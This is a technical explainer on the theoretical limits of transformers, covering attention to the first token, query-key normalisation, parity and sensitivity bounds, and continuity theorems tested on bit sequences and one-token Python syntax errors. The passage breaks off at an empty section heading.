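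Most of GPT-2's position vectors have about the same variance, but the one at position 0 has a much larger variance. Kamoda and colleagues found that this position has a negative raw score. Dividing by the large scale brings that score close to zero, which gives the first token an exceptionally high score compared with the others. This is the same effect as in the example with raw scores of −6.

The division in layer normalisation cannot make a negative score positive, so the first token stands out only if the other scores are well below zero. At position 500 in heads 1 and 7, the nearest tokens have higher position scores, and the softmax suppresses the first token's advantage.

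Because the first position vector is so large, replacing the first token should have relatively little effect on the scale. If the position vector contributes a variance of 8 and the embedding contributes 1, doubling the embedding's variance increases the scale by only 5%. If both contributed 1, the same change would increase it by 22%. These figures assume that the two variances add, which is roughly right for GPT-2, because Kamoda and colleagues found very little covariance between the two kinds of vector.

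They based their explanation on GPT-2's weights and didn't test it by removing the scaling. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) removed it by replacing each token's scale with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuning the models to adapt. The loss rose only slightly. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%, so most of this pattern can occur without token-specific scales. The original model may still use them, since the altered one could have learned another method during fine-tuning. In the first layer of the altered model, the factoring into position and token is exact.

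Later layers of GPT-2 favour the first position differently, through a positive score. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* that in layers 4 to 11, the position signal aligns positively with the query bias at the first position and negatively at the others. Setting the first token's embedding to zero left the average attention to it at 0.56, while giving it the second token's position vector cut that to 0.02. These heads therefore attend to the first position almost regardless of which token is there.

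### Does normalising queries and keys remove the effect?

GPT-2's numbers don't carry over directly to newer models. Llama 3 and Gemma 2, for example, have no query bias and use RoPE instead of adding position vectors. But in these models too, a longer key makes a positive score higher and a negative score lower, because a score is proportional to the query's length, the key's length and the cosine of the angle between them.

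*Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) reports that key lengths vary widely within the layers of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that uses RoPE. The measurements come from a single short text and combine all the heads in a layer, so they don't show how much the lengths vary from token to token within one head.

Query-key normalisation, which OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 use, rescales queries and keys to a standard size just before the dot product. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, prove that when epsilon is zero, multiplying a token's vector by any positive number no longer changes its scores. When epsilon is positive, the remaining sensitivity falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube of the vector's length for large enough vectors.

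They also tested whether models with 190 million parameters use key lengths, by exchanging the lengths between sequences at the same position while keeping the keys' directions. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention but by only 0.00012 with query-key normalisation.

However, normalising the key's length doesn't make the position term independent of the token in a model that adds position vectors to embeddings. Suppose the query points along the first axis. If the position contributes (−3, 0) to the key and the token contributes (0, 4), the key is (−3, 4), which has length 5, so the normalised score is −0.6. If a new token contributes (0, 8), the raw score is still −3, but the key's length is now 8.5 and the normalised score is −0.35. With a learned multiplier of 10, the scores are −6 and −3.5, so the substitution increases the token's weight relative to the others by a factor of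 12. The score changes because a larger token contribution makes the position a smaller part of the normalised key.

RoPE avoids this in the first layer because the model rotates the key after normalising it, and rotation doesn't change its length. A substitution can still change the key's direction. It can also change the key's length in one head if the model normalises all heads together, because normalisation then fixes only their combined length. According to *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026), OLMo 3 normalises all heads together, while Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 normalise each head separately.

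Query-key normalisation may also make long texts harder for models to handle. Bertsch and colleagues trained 26 comparable models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they removed query-key normalisation from the OLMo 3 design and moved layer normalisation to before each attention and feed-forward step, its score on HELMET, a set of long-context tests, rose by 6 points. The reverse changes lowered the Llama 3 design's score by 3.8 points. Each comparison changed two things, but Bertsch and colleagues report that query-key normalisation had the larger effect. One possible reason is that a head can no longer widen its margin by lengthening its query and key vectors, so only the learned multipliers can widen it.

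Query-key normalisation also did not make models less sensitive to replaced words. When Tao and colleagues replaced 5% of the words in a text with "AAA", perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 56% with standard attention (from 122.8 to 191.7) and by 59% with query-key normalisation (from 111.8 to 177.7).

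## Parity, where every token decides the answer

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 if it contains an even number. The string 1011 contains three 1s, so its parity is 1. Flipping any one of its four bits makes the number of 1s even, so the parity becomes 0.

A person can compute parity by reading left to right and remembering a single bit. A recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time, can do the same at any length. Parity is much harder for transformers, which read all the tokens at once. Moving tokens around never changes the answer, yet the best-known ways to build a transformer for parity work by looking up a position.

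### Average sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at a string is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the function's value. The function's average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of the same length.

Every string of n bits has a sensitivity of n under parity, so the average is also n. The majority function outputs 1 when more than half of the bits are 1s, and 0 otherwise. With three bits, 000 and 111 have a sensitivity of 0 under majority, because flipping any one bit doesn't change the output. The other six strings each have a sensitivity of 2, so the average is 12/8, or 1.5, compared with 3 for parity.

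| Function | 3 bits | 101 bits | 10,001 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | 101 | 10,001 |
| Majority | 1.5 | 8.0 | 80 |
| Value of the first bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average sensitivity of a function with a yes-or-no answer is at most n, the number of input bits, and only parity and its negation reach n. This makes parity the hardest test of whether a model responds to a changed token that matters. A model that misses one bit can do no better than chance, even if it processes all the others correctly. Parity is a much weaker test of whether a model ignores changes that don't matter, because changing any single bit changes the answer.

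### The shrinking influence of one token

Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that the 1/n bound on the effect of a substitution holds for any fixed number of heads and layers, as long as scores and values stay bounded.

The proof follows the change upwards through the layers. At the changed position, the vector may change by a constant amount. Any other position receives that change through an attention weight of order 1/n. It also receives an average of the changes at the remaining positions, which are themselves of order 1/n. The feed-forward network can enlarge a difference only by a constant factor. Each layer therefore makes the constant larger but keeps the factor 1/n. (Hahn's written proof treats the attention weights as fixed. They change too, but only by a total of order 1/n, so the result stands.)

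Changing one bit of a string reverses the correct answer, but it barely changes the output of a transformer of this kind when the string is long. Hahn concluded that as the strings get longer, the model's cross-entropy, which rises as it gives the right answer less probability, approaches the level of guessing.

However, two nearly equal outputs can fall on opposite sides of a threshold, so the bound limits a model's confidence but not its accuracy. Hahn proved outright failure only for hard attention, in which each head reads just the token with the highest score. Fixing a small fraction of the bits can then draw every head's attention to them, so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits and flipping any other bit has no effect.

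Both results concern very long strings. Hahn points out that for any maximum length, someone can build a transformer that computes parity perfectly up to that length.

### Turning a count into a position

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer by hand that is right at every length. Let n be the number of tokens, including a start token at position 0, and let k be the number of 1s. The position vector at position i contains i/n and a number that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. The model then works as follows:

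1. In the first layer, a head attends equally to all the tokens, which gives it k/n. It also gets 1/n from the start token.
2. At each position, the feed-forward network compares i/n with k/n. It writes a mark of size 1/n where i equals k and writes 0 everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if the mark is at an odd position and negative if it is at an even one.

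The model finds the parity of the bits by looking up a position. For 1011, k is 3, so the mark is at position 3 and the answer is "odd". Flipping the first bit lowers k to 2, which moves the mark to position 2 and reverses the answer. Flipping any other bit also moves the mark by one place.

Chiang and Cholak ran this model on strings of up to 1,000 bits and found no errors. But its confidence falls quickly with length, as Hahn's bound requires. The mark has size 1/n and the second layer gives it a weight of order 1/n, so for even n the final score is at most 2/n². With 100 tokens, the model gives the right answer a probability of at most 0.50005.

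Layer normalisation can restore the model's confidence if epsilon is zero. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that produces the vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0), where s is the tiny final score. Normalisation rescales this vector to a standard size no matter how small s is, so confidence no longer depends on length. Hahn's proof does not cover this case because it assumes a fixed limit on how much any step can enlarge a difference, and layer normalisation has such a limit only when epsilon is positive. In Chiang and Cholak's tests, normalisation with a positive epsilon lowered the cross-entropy, but the cross-entropy still rose towards the level of guessing as strings got longer.

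They then tried to train transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position vectors, but none of the settings they tried worked. To see why, they varied the weight that computes k/n in the hand-built model. Its correct value is 1, and the loss oscillated rapidly as they moved away from it. This happens because small changes in the weight move the mark. In a string with 500 ones, a weight of 1.002 moves the mark from position 500 to position 501, which flips the answer. A weight of 1.004 moves it to position 502, and the answer is right again. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, so these oscillations make the correct weight hard to find.

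Whether suitable weights exist is therefore a separate question from whether training can find them. A third question is whether weights that work at the training length also work on longer strings.

### Sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, connected the second and third questions to average sensitivity. They start with the amount by which layer normalisation enlarges small vectors. For each layer they take the largest such enlargement at any position, and they multiply these across layers to get what they call the blowup. Leaving out a negligible term, they prove that

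C × (average of blowup²) ≥ average sensitivity / √(n log n)

where C depends on the size of the model's weights, embeddings and position vectors. For parity, the right-hand side is about 5 for 100 bits and 33 for 10,000. As the strings grow, either the weights or the blowup must therefore grow too. For majority, the right-hand side slowly shrinks, so the inequality demands nothing.

Suppose a transformer computes parity exactly, with outputs of +1 and −1, and someone adds a little random noise to all its weights. The paper's main theorem shows that, however small the noise, the average squared change in the output is at least close to 1 on long enough strings, provided the model's vectors are wide enough for its number of layers. The squared change would be 1 if the noise reduced every output to 0. The model depends on enlarging tiny differences, and a small change to the weights usually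 disrupts that enlargement.

The weights that compute parity lie in a sharp minimum, where the loss is low but rises steeply in almost every direction. Multiplying the first layer's scores by the logarithm of the length helps with tasks that depend on a single token, but it does not remove this problem.

The theorem is also relevant to longer inputs. Training almost never ends at exactly the right weights, and weights that are slightly off can be accurate at the training length but fail on much longer strings, even if the nearby minimum works at every length.

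Hahn and Rofin tested these predictions on transformers without a causal mask. They trained ten models for each function at each length from 4 to 30 bits. To measure sharpness, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose.

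Training sometimes found parity in these experiments, since Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that failed to converge and analysed the rest. In 39 successful runs at 25 bits, the loss dropped suddenly to zero just as the sharpness jumped. After that, a training rule called weight decay shrank the weights while the blowup grew, which is the trade-off in the inequality above. These runs show that training can find parity at a fixed, short length, but they do not test the trained models on longer strings.

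When the training data leave the answer open, transformers tend to give answers that depend less on single tokens than the true function does. In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin generated random functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The models' answers on the remaining strings gave a function with a lower average sensitivity than the original, and the effect was stronger with less training data.

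The theory covers only very long strings and models without a causal mask. It also describes the shape of the loss but not the path that training takes through it, so it makes it plausible that training is difficult but doesn't prove it.

### Writing down the running parity

Parity becomes much easier if the model can write intermediate results, called a scratchpad or chain of thought. For 1011, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, the parities of the first one, two, three and four bits. Each new entry depends on two bits, the previous entry and the next bit of the input. The sensitivity of each step therefore stays constant as the string grows, and the sharpness theorem no longer implies a sharp minimum. Hahn and Rofin trained a model this way and found low sharpness even at lengths of around 300.

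The task still depends on position with a scratchpad, because at step i the model has to retrieve the i-th bit and not a neighbouring one. The scratchpad replaces one very delicate count with n ordinary positional lookups.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to multiply sequences of elements from a finite group. Parity is the case where the group has two elements. Models that learned to write out the chain of running products solved every length from 8 to 128, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased the chain before the answer. For some groups, the paper's theory implies that no transformer with a fixed number of layers could do better than chance on long inputs without a chain, if a widely believed but unproved conjecture in complexity theory is true. This doesn't explain the drop for parity, which Chiang and Cholak's hand-built model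 computes without a chain, so the drop there shows only that these models had learned to rely on what they wrote.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) studies how writing a chain affects learning, using an idealised learner that finds flat minima with small weights. The upper bound on this learner's error on parity grows linearly with length when the model writes a chain and exponentially when it does not. This gap suggests that learning without a chain is harder but does not prove it, because both results are only upper bounds.

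Some results with "parity" in their titles are about a different task, in which the answer is the parity of k particular bits that the learner must find. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) cites a proof that no gradient-based method with finite precision can solve this task in polynomial time if all inputs are equally likely. It also cites a proof, from *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), that transformers can solve it in about log k reasoning steps. The transformer combines bits in pairs and then pairs of pairs, so eight bits take three rounds. The hardness proof does not carry over directly to the case where every bit counts, because part of the difficulty is finding the right bits.

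### Why one layer is not enough

The hand-built model has two layers. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that one layer is not enough. Any function computed by a one-layer transformer has an average sensitivity of at most about √n times a power of log n. Parity has an average sensitivity of n, which exceeds that limit when the strings are long enough.

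The idea is easiest to see with one head and two bits, followed by a fixed last token, which makes the query fixed too. Each bit x adds a to the head's numerator if x is 0 and b if x is 1, which equals a + (b − a)x. The denominator has the same form, so the output is a ratio N/D of two linear functions of the bits, and D is always positive.

Suppose the model answers "odd" when N/D is greater than some threshold t. That is the same as asking whether F = N − tD is positive, and F is also linear. Any linear function satisfies

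F(00) + F(11) = F(01) + F(10)

For parity, the right-hand side would have to be positive and the left-hand side zero or negative, which is impossible.

With more heads and a feed-forward network, the model can combine several such ratios in complicated ways. Kozachinskiy and colleagues handle this in three steps:

1. They write the whole computation after the heads as a logical formula about real numbers. The formula's size depends on the model but not on n.
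2. A classical theorem by Tarski and Seidenberg turns this formula into a fixed number of comparisons between polynomials, whose degree is also independent of n.
3. A theorem by Kane limits the average sensitivity of the sign of any such polynomial to √n times a power of log n. Flipping a bit can change the model's answer only if it changes the outcome of at least one comparison, so the limit for the whole model is only a constant factor higher.

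The square root cannot be improved, because one head can compute majority by averaging the bits and comparing the result with one half, and majority has average sensitivity of about 0.8√n.

The theorem allows unlimited precision and any position vectors, including ones that depend on the sequence length. Its model has no layer normalisation, but the same argument should extend to models that have it, even when epsilon is zero, because polynomial equations can also express a square root.

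Because Kozachinskiy and colleagues assume a fixed model and a long enough string, their result doesn't give the length at which a given model fails. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves that k heads in one layer without a feed-forward network can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1. The proof extends the two-bit argument above. Multiplying out the denominators of k heads gives a sum of terms, each of which depends on at most k bits. The proof then adds the sum's values over all strings of k + 1 bits with even parity and subtracts its values over those with odd parity. No term depends on all k + 1 bits, so each one cancels and the total is zero. If the model computed parity, the total could not be zero. Wider vectors or higher precision do not help, so 1,000 bits require 1,000 heads.

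A more powerful step after attention lowers the number of heads required. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, lets the model apply a ratio of polynomials to the heads' combined output. For a string of n bits, the number of heads times the degree of these polynomials must be at least n/4. With a degree of 10, 1,000 bits need at least 25 heads. If the feed-forward network can grow with the string's length, one head is enough, because it can compute the share of 1s and a large network can store the right answer for each possible count.

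### Four layers with ordinary softmax

Two is therefore the smallest number of layers that can compute parity, but the two-layer model of Chiang and Cholak needs position vectors that change with the total length. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed this dependence by using three layers. But their version does not work with a causal mask, and they set no limit on how fast the position vectors grow. A two-layer construction by Yang and colleagues (2025) works with a causal mask, but it needs hard attention and an epsilon of zero.

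The four-layer construction of Kozachinskiy and colleagues avoids all of these conditions. It uses softmax without layer normalisation and works with or without a causal mask. The position vector at position i does not depend on the total length, and its size is at most a polynomial in i.

As in the two-layer model, the aim is to find position k, where k is the number of 1s, and check whether it is even or odd. Suppose first that the string has at least one 1 and that k is at most a small fraction of n. Three layers then suffice:

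1. A head gives every 1 the same weight and every 0 a weight smaller by a factor of α/n, where α is a small constant. However many 0s there are, together they count for less than one 1 multiplied by α. The head's output, γ, is 10/(1 + ρ), where ρ = α(1/k − 1/n), so it encodes the count.
2. The next head weights position i in proportion to i to the power γ and averages the values i¹⁰. The result is close to n¹⁰ × (11 + ρ)/(21 + 11ρ), an enormous number that still encodes k. A feed-forward network with fixed weights could not multiply by n in this way, so the growing position vectors do it.
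3. The last head uses this number to give position i a score that, apart from an amount shared by all positions, is roughly proportional to −n¹⁰(1/i − 1/k)². The score is highest at i = k. Since the values are +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones, the head's output is close to +1 if k is even and −1 if k is odd.

Even next to the peak, 1/i and 1/k differ by roughly 1/k² or more, and k is less than n. The score at position k is therefore higher than any other by an amount proportional to at least n⁶, far more than the logarithmic margin required for softmax.

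The extra layer comes at the start and handles strings with no 1s or too many. It makes M strings, where M is a fixed even number. Each string keeps every M-th bit of the original, starting at a different position, and has 0s elsewhere except for one added 1. Every new string has at least one 1 but not too many. Because M is even, the added 1s do not affect the overall parity. M heads process these strings in parallel, and the final feed-forward network combines their results.

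This model can be confident without layer normalisation because its position vectors grow. Hahn's bound applies only to vectors of limited size, as does the continuity theorem of Pasten and colleagues, which requires compact positional encodings.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues assume exact arithmetic. When k is a fixed fraction of n, the winning margin can be as small as about n⁶, while the terms that make up the scores near the peak are about n⁹. The precision needed therefore grows roughly with the cube of the length, so any fixed number format fails on long enough sequences.

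The model is also sensitive to small changes in its weights. Changing the weight on the 1/i² part of the score by 0.1% moves the peak from position 1,000 to a neighbouring position, which reverses the answer for a string with 1,000 ones. This weakness is similar to the one Hahn and Rofin describe, although their theorem does not cover this model because the theorem's constant C grows with the largest position vector. Kozachinskiy and colleagues did not train any transformers, so it is unknown whether gradient descent could find weights like these.

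## A long run of zeros and a one-token syntax error

Most language models, unlike the four-layer parity model, use positional encodings that stay within fixed bounds, such as RoPE. Pasten and colleagues proved that for these models, a small enough change to a prompt cannot change the prediction by much, however long the prompt is. They call this continuity. As a result, no such model can keep predicting both an endless run of zeros and certain sequences that are almost all zeros. It is harder to establish whether the same limit explains the errors of real models.

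### The continuity theorem

The theorem covers transformers with a causal mask and compact positional encoding. For any such model and any tolerance ε, such as 0.1, there is a fraction δ such that changing at most that fraction of a sequence's tokens, while keeping its length and last token the same, changes the probability of each possible next token by at most ε.

The same δ works for every text and every length. If δ were 0.01, replacing any 10 tokens out of 1,000, or any 1,000 out of 100,000, could not change any probability by more than 0.1. The theorem would guarantee nothing for a sequence of fewer than 100 tokens, because a single substitution would change more than 1% of the sequence.

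For a model without a causal mask, this follows from Hahn's 1/n bound. If one substitution changes the output by at most K/n, then k successive substitutions change it by at most K·k/n, where k/n is the fraction of tokens changed.

### Why the causal mask makes the proof harder

With a causal mask, the token at position j averages over only j tokens, so an earlier token's weight is of order 1/j rather than 1/n. Replacing the first of 10,000 tokens can strongly change the vectors at positions 2, 3 and 4, though it hardly affects position 5,000. In the next layer, the last token averages over all these changed vectors. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is about ln n, the output after two layers can change by an amount of order (ln n)/n, and each further layer can add another factor of ln n. The effect of one substitution still fades as the sequence gets longer, but it can exceed the 1/n bound.

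Several changes near the start are worse. If the first 10 of 10,000 tokens change, only 0.1% of the sequence differs, but half of the context for the token at position 20 is new.

Pasten and colleagues deal with this by allowing some exceptions in every layer. They call two sequences of vectors similar to within δ if the vectors differ by at most δ at all but a fraction δ of the positions. They then prove that if the vectors entering a layer are similar enough, and the two last vectors are close enough, the same is true of the vectors leaving it. The argument for one layer has three steps:

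1. Scores are bounded, so their exponentials lie between two positive numbers c and C. The exceptions therefore get at most δC/c of the last token's attention. The other keys and values have barely moved, so the last token's average barely moves either.
2. Because of the mask, every earlier position is the last position of a shorter sequence. Step 1 applies there too, unless the position is itself an exception or has too many exceptions before it.
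3. Too many exceptions can come before a position only if it is near the start. With 10 changed tokens out of 10,000, at most 1% of the context is new at any position from 1,000 onwards. The proof counts the earlier positions as further exceptions and moves on to the next layer.

In this example, the share of exceptions grows from 0.1% to about 10% in one layer, so the proof has to start with a very small δ. Even with the most favourable constants, outputs similar to within ε require inputs similar to within about ε²/2. For a tolerance of 0.1, δ is 0.005 with two layers, 0.0000125 with three and less than a ten-billionth with four. With four layers, a single substitution would fall within δ only in a sequence of about 13 billion tokens.

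A more careful proof could give a much larger δ, but the constants from the one-layer bound, such as exp(2B), would still multiply across layers. Pasten and colleagues don't calculate δ for any real model, so the theorem guarantees that a threshold exists without giving a usable value.

### Zeros and powers of two

Pasten and colleagues say that a model "eventually learns" an infinite sequence if, from some length on, the correct next token is more probable than any other by at least a fixed gap g. The gap can be tiny and can differ between sequences, but it must not shrink as the prompt grows.

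We compare the all-zero sequence with one that has a 1 at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a 0 everywhere else. Suppose a model eventually learns the all-zero sequence with gap g, and let δ be the fraction that continuity gives for a tolerance of g/3. We give the model the second sequence up to the token before position 2ᵏ. This prompt has 2ᵏ − 1 tokens, of which k are 1s, and it ends in 0, like the all-zero prompt.

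The share of 1s is about 1% for k = 10 and 0.002% for k = 20. Once this share is below δ, every probability is within g/3 of its value after zeros alone. After zeros alone, 0 was more probable than 1 by at least g, so it is still more probable by at least g/3. The model therefore predicts 0, but the correct token is 1. The same error occurs at every later power of two, so the model does not eventually learn the second sequence.

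The general result is called isolation. Every sequence that a model eventually learns has a region around it in which the model eventually learns no other sequence, except those that differ from it in only finitely many places. In particular, a compact model can eventually learn at most one of the all-zeros sequence and the three sequences that use 1s among zeros to mark the powers of two, the squares and the primes.

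A model can fail to learn a sequence in this sense and still be very accurate. A model that always answers 0 makes only 20 errors in the first million tokens of the powers-of-two sequence. The argument can also require extremely long sequences. Primes thin out so slowly that if δ were 1%, the contradiction would appear only after more than 10⁴³ tokens.

Isolation also rules out learning all periodic sequences. A sequence that repeats k − 1 zeros and a 1 differs from the all-zeros sequence in 1/k of its positions, which is below δ for large enough k. However, for any finite set of periodic sequences, some compact model eventually learns them all.

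### Ways around the theorem

Both results depend on conditions that some models don't meet.

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Positional encodings stay bounded | Margins can grow with length, as in the four-layer parity model |
| Scores have no multiplier that grows with length | One token can keep a fixed share of attention at any length |
| Every visible token gets some weight | A head can ignore the tokens that would dilute a change |
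| Layer normalisation has a positive epsilon | Normalisation can enlarge an arbitrarily small difference |
| The last token stays the same | The query changes, and with it all the scores |
| The number of layers and written reasoning steps is fixed | A scratchpad can split the task into many easy steps |
| The correct token leads by a fixed gap (isolation only) | The model can stay right by an ever smaller amount |

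The theorem still applies to a model that takes a few reasoning steps, because extra layers could do the same computation. This argument fails only if the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

The fixed gap is the most debatable condition. With it, a single low sampling temperature can bring the probability of the correct token as close to 1 as desired at every length. Without it, a model could be correct at every length but become less confident as length grows, as Chiang and Cholak's parity model does without layer normalisation. The "doubts" and "dilemmas" in the paper's title refer to this trade-off, in which a model either loses confidence with length or fails on some sequences.

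### Representational collapse

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) had earlier proved a similar result about an added token. They compare a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. As the sequence grows, the two versions' final vectors at the last position become arbitrarily close, which they call representational collapse. Computers store these vectors with limited precision, so a model eventually can't tell a sequence of n ones from a sequence of n + 1 and has to miscount at least one of the two sequences.

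Their proof assumes that positional information fades to zero with distance. RoPE does not meet this condition because its rotations repeat. Pasten and colleagues require only a bounded positional encoding, and they present their result as much more general. But their theorem compares sequences of equal length, so it does not cover adding a repeated token, and neither result is a special case of the other. Other kinds of attention can avoid the collapse. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) constructs a counterexample with entmax, a replacement for softmax that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero.

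Barbero and colleagues measured the collapse in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the 1s in two prompts, one of which had an extra 1. When the prompts contained only 1s, the difference between the final vectors was close to the limit of the computer's precision at a length of around 50. The difference shrank more slowly with random digits. When they asked the model to copy a run of 1s, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

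They also asked Gemini 1.5, one of the leading models at the time, for the last digit of a run of 1s followed by a single 0. It began to answer "one" when the sequence reached about 300 digits. It did much better when asked for the first digit of a 0 followed by 1s. A hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 also improved the results considerably, so the model could often still find the 0 at these lengths.

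Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformer language models give different prompts different internal vectors, except at exceptional settings of the weights. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. This is consistent with continuity, which limits the distance between two vectors but does not make it zero. In practice, it matters whether the later steps can turn such a small difference into a different answer.

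Details become harder to recover as the text grows. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained decoders to reconstruct a text from the vector at its last token in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. The reconstructions' word-overlap score with the original fell from about 0.60 for 8-token texts to 0.36 for 64-token texts, though they preserved the general topic much better. A better decoder might recover more, so these scores are a lower limit on what the vector contains.

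### 190 zeros

To look for continuity in practice, Pasten and colleagues gave 12 open models the instruction "Complete the sequence with 0s and 1s:" followed by 190 zeros. They changed between 1% and 50% of the zeros to 1s at random positions, but never changed the last zero. For each percentage, they made 100 sequences and counted how often the most likely next token was no longer 0.

When 1% of the digits were changed, a single digit, no model ever switched from answering 0. At 5%, or nine digits, all but two models still always answered 0. Switches became more common only when at least 20% of the digits had changed. Some of the smallest models, such as GPT-2, were among the more sensitive.

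These results agree with the theorem but are weak evidence for it. A person who sees one 1 among 189 zeros would also expect another 0, and a model with no limit on its sensitivity could give the same answers. The experiment also records only the most likely token, while the theorem concerns all the probabilities, which may have changed even though the most likely token stayed the same.

Changing digits near the end of the sequence switched the prediction most often, changing those in the middle did so less often, and changing those near the start almost never did. The theorem treats all positions before the last alike, so it doesn't predict this pattern. A simpler explanation is that recent digits are usually the best guide to the next one. When Pasten and colleagues multiplied the scores by the logarithm of the length, so that the theorem no longer applied, the models became much more sensitive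 to changed digits.

### One wrong token in a Python function

The syntax test is more informative because changing the token changes the correct answer. Pasten and colleagues used 100 Python functions, each in a correct version and a version with one wrong token. Each prompt contained two worked examples, the function to be judged, and an instruction to answer 1 if the code would compile and 0 if not. All prompts ended with the same words, so they met the condition on the last token.

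The table shows how often a model answered the two versions differently in Pasten and colleagues' tests. They used one set of functions with more than 100 tokens and another with fewer.

| Model | Functions | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | long | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | long | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | long | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | long | 21% |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | long | 74 of 99 pairs |
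| o3-mini (reasoning model) | long | 79 of 99 pairs |
| GPT-2, Gemma 2B, Gemma 2 2B | short | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | short | 15% |
| phi-2 | short | 66% |
| Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini (three versions) | short | 82–86% |

They conclude that the theorem's consequences may well matter at practical scales. The table gives some reason for doubt. The instructions and questions alone take up more than 100 tokens, so one changed token is less than 1% of even a short prompt. Yet the three small Phi models, which are also compact transformers, usually changed their answer. A model whose output changes substantially after an edit must have a threshold δ smaller than that edit, so the theorem did not prevent these models from reacting to a one-token error at this length.

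On the same short functions, GPT-2 and two Gemma models never changed their answer. They may be unable to do the task, since a model that can't recognise syntax errors will give the same answer at any length. Phi-4, which gave one answer to every long prompt, may also be unable to do it. Gemma 3 4B and 12B differ by only two functions out of 100, which Pasten and colleagues take as a sign that larger models are more sensitive.

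One could test the theorem's explanation by taking a model that responds to an error in a short prompt and adding more and more harmless code to that prompt. If dilution is the cause, the error's effect should fade as the prompt grows. The published results don't allow this comparison because no model appears in both the short and the long set.

The reasoning models missed the error in 20% to 25% of pairs. Pasten and colleagues take this as a sign that chain of thought cannot always escape continuity. But they note that their theorem does not cover models whose number of reasoning steps grows with the input, so these errors may have another cause.

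### Periodic sequences

In the third experiment, the prompt was a block of zeros ending in a 1, repeated one to ten times and followed by a single 0. The model had to continue the pattern for 505 tokens without a mistake. Pasten and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on block lengths from 2 to 40 and found a length beyond which the model failed. They then tested 17 models with ten repetitions. Most did well with blocks of up to about 10 tokens and failed beyond some longer length, though Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B showed no such limit.

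Llama 2 7B's failure resembles the isolation proof. As blocks got longer, the gap between the two most likely tokens narrowed at the point where the model should have written a 1, until it wrote another 0 instead.

However, isolation does not prevent any model from learning all the blocks from 2 to 40, because they form a finite set. The effect of repetition also points to a different cause. Showing Llama 2 7B more blocks raised the critical length. Repetition leaves the proportion of 1s almost unchanged, which is all that the distance from an all-zero sequence measures, but it gives the model more evidence of the pattern. The task also requires counting up to 39 zeros, which is hard for many language models in any case.

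### Copying with one changed bit

A later experiment varies the length and uses a change that alters the correct output. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) apply the continuity theorem to copying strings of bits. Suppose a compact model correctly copies every prefix of some infinite string, with each correct bit ahead of the other by at least a fixed gap. If one bit is then flipped in a long enough prefix, continuity implies that the model's most likely output is still the original string, so its copy is wrong.

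The researchers compared a string of N zeros with one of N − 1 zeros followed by a 1, using the language model Gemma 3 4B and a small transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits. A stop symbol or further text followed each string, so both inputs ended with the same token. As N grew, each model's predictions for the two strings became more similar. The probability of copying the zeros stayed high at most lengths, but the probability of correctly copying the string with the final 1 collapsed.

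This is the closest match between the theorem and a real model's behaviour, but it has other possible explanations. To write the final 1 in the right place, a model has to keep track of how many zeros it has written, and it can miscount even if it has detected the 1. Veličković and colleagues report that Gemma sometimes tried to end the copy too early, which made the measurements noisy, and they connect this to its trouble with counting. The small transformer may also have failed on longer strings because it was not trained on any.

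The paper's main concern is that perplexity can hide such errors. Perplexity depends on the average loss over all tokens, so one confident mistake barely changes it in a long copy. If a model gives 999 correct bits a probability of 0.999 each and the one flipped bit a probability of 0.001, the average loss is 0.008, close to the 0.001 of a perfect copy with the same confidence. Veličković and colleagues show that when a model is trained on average loss, the signal for correcting the error also vanishes as the sequence length N grows. Their proof assumes that every prediction approaches its target, which is false at the flipped bit, but the result still holds because averaging divides that one error by N.

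### Unchanged answers in short lists

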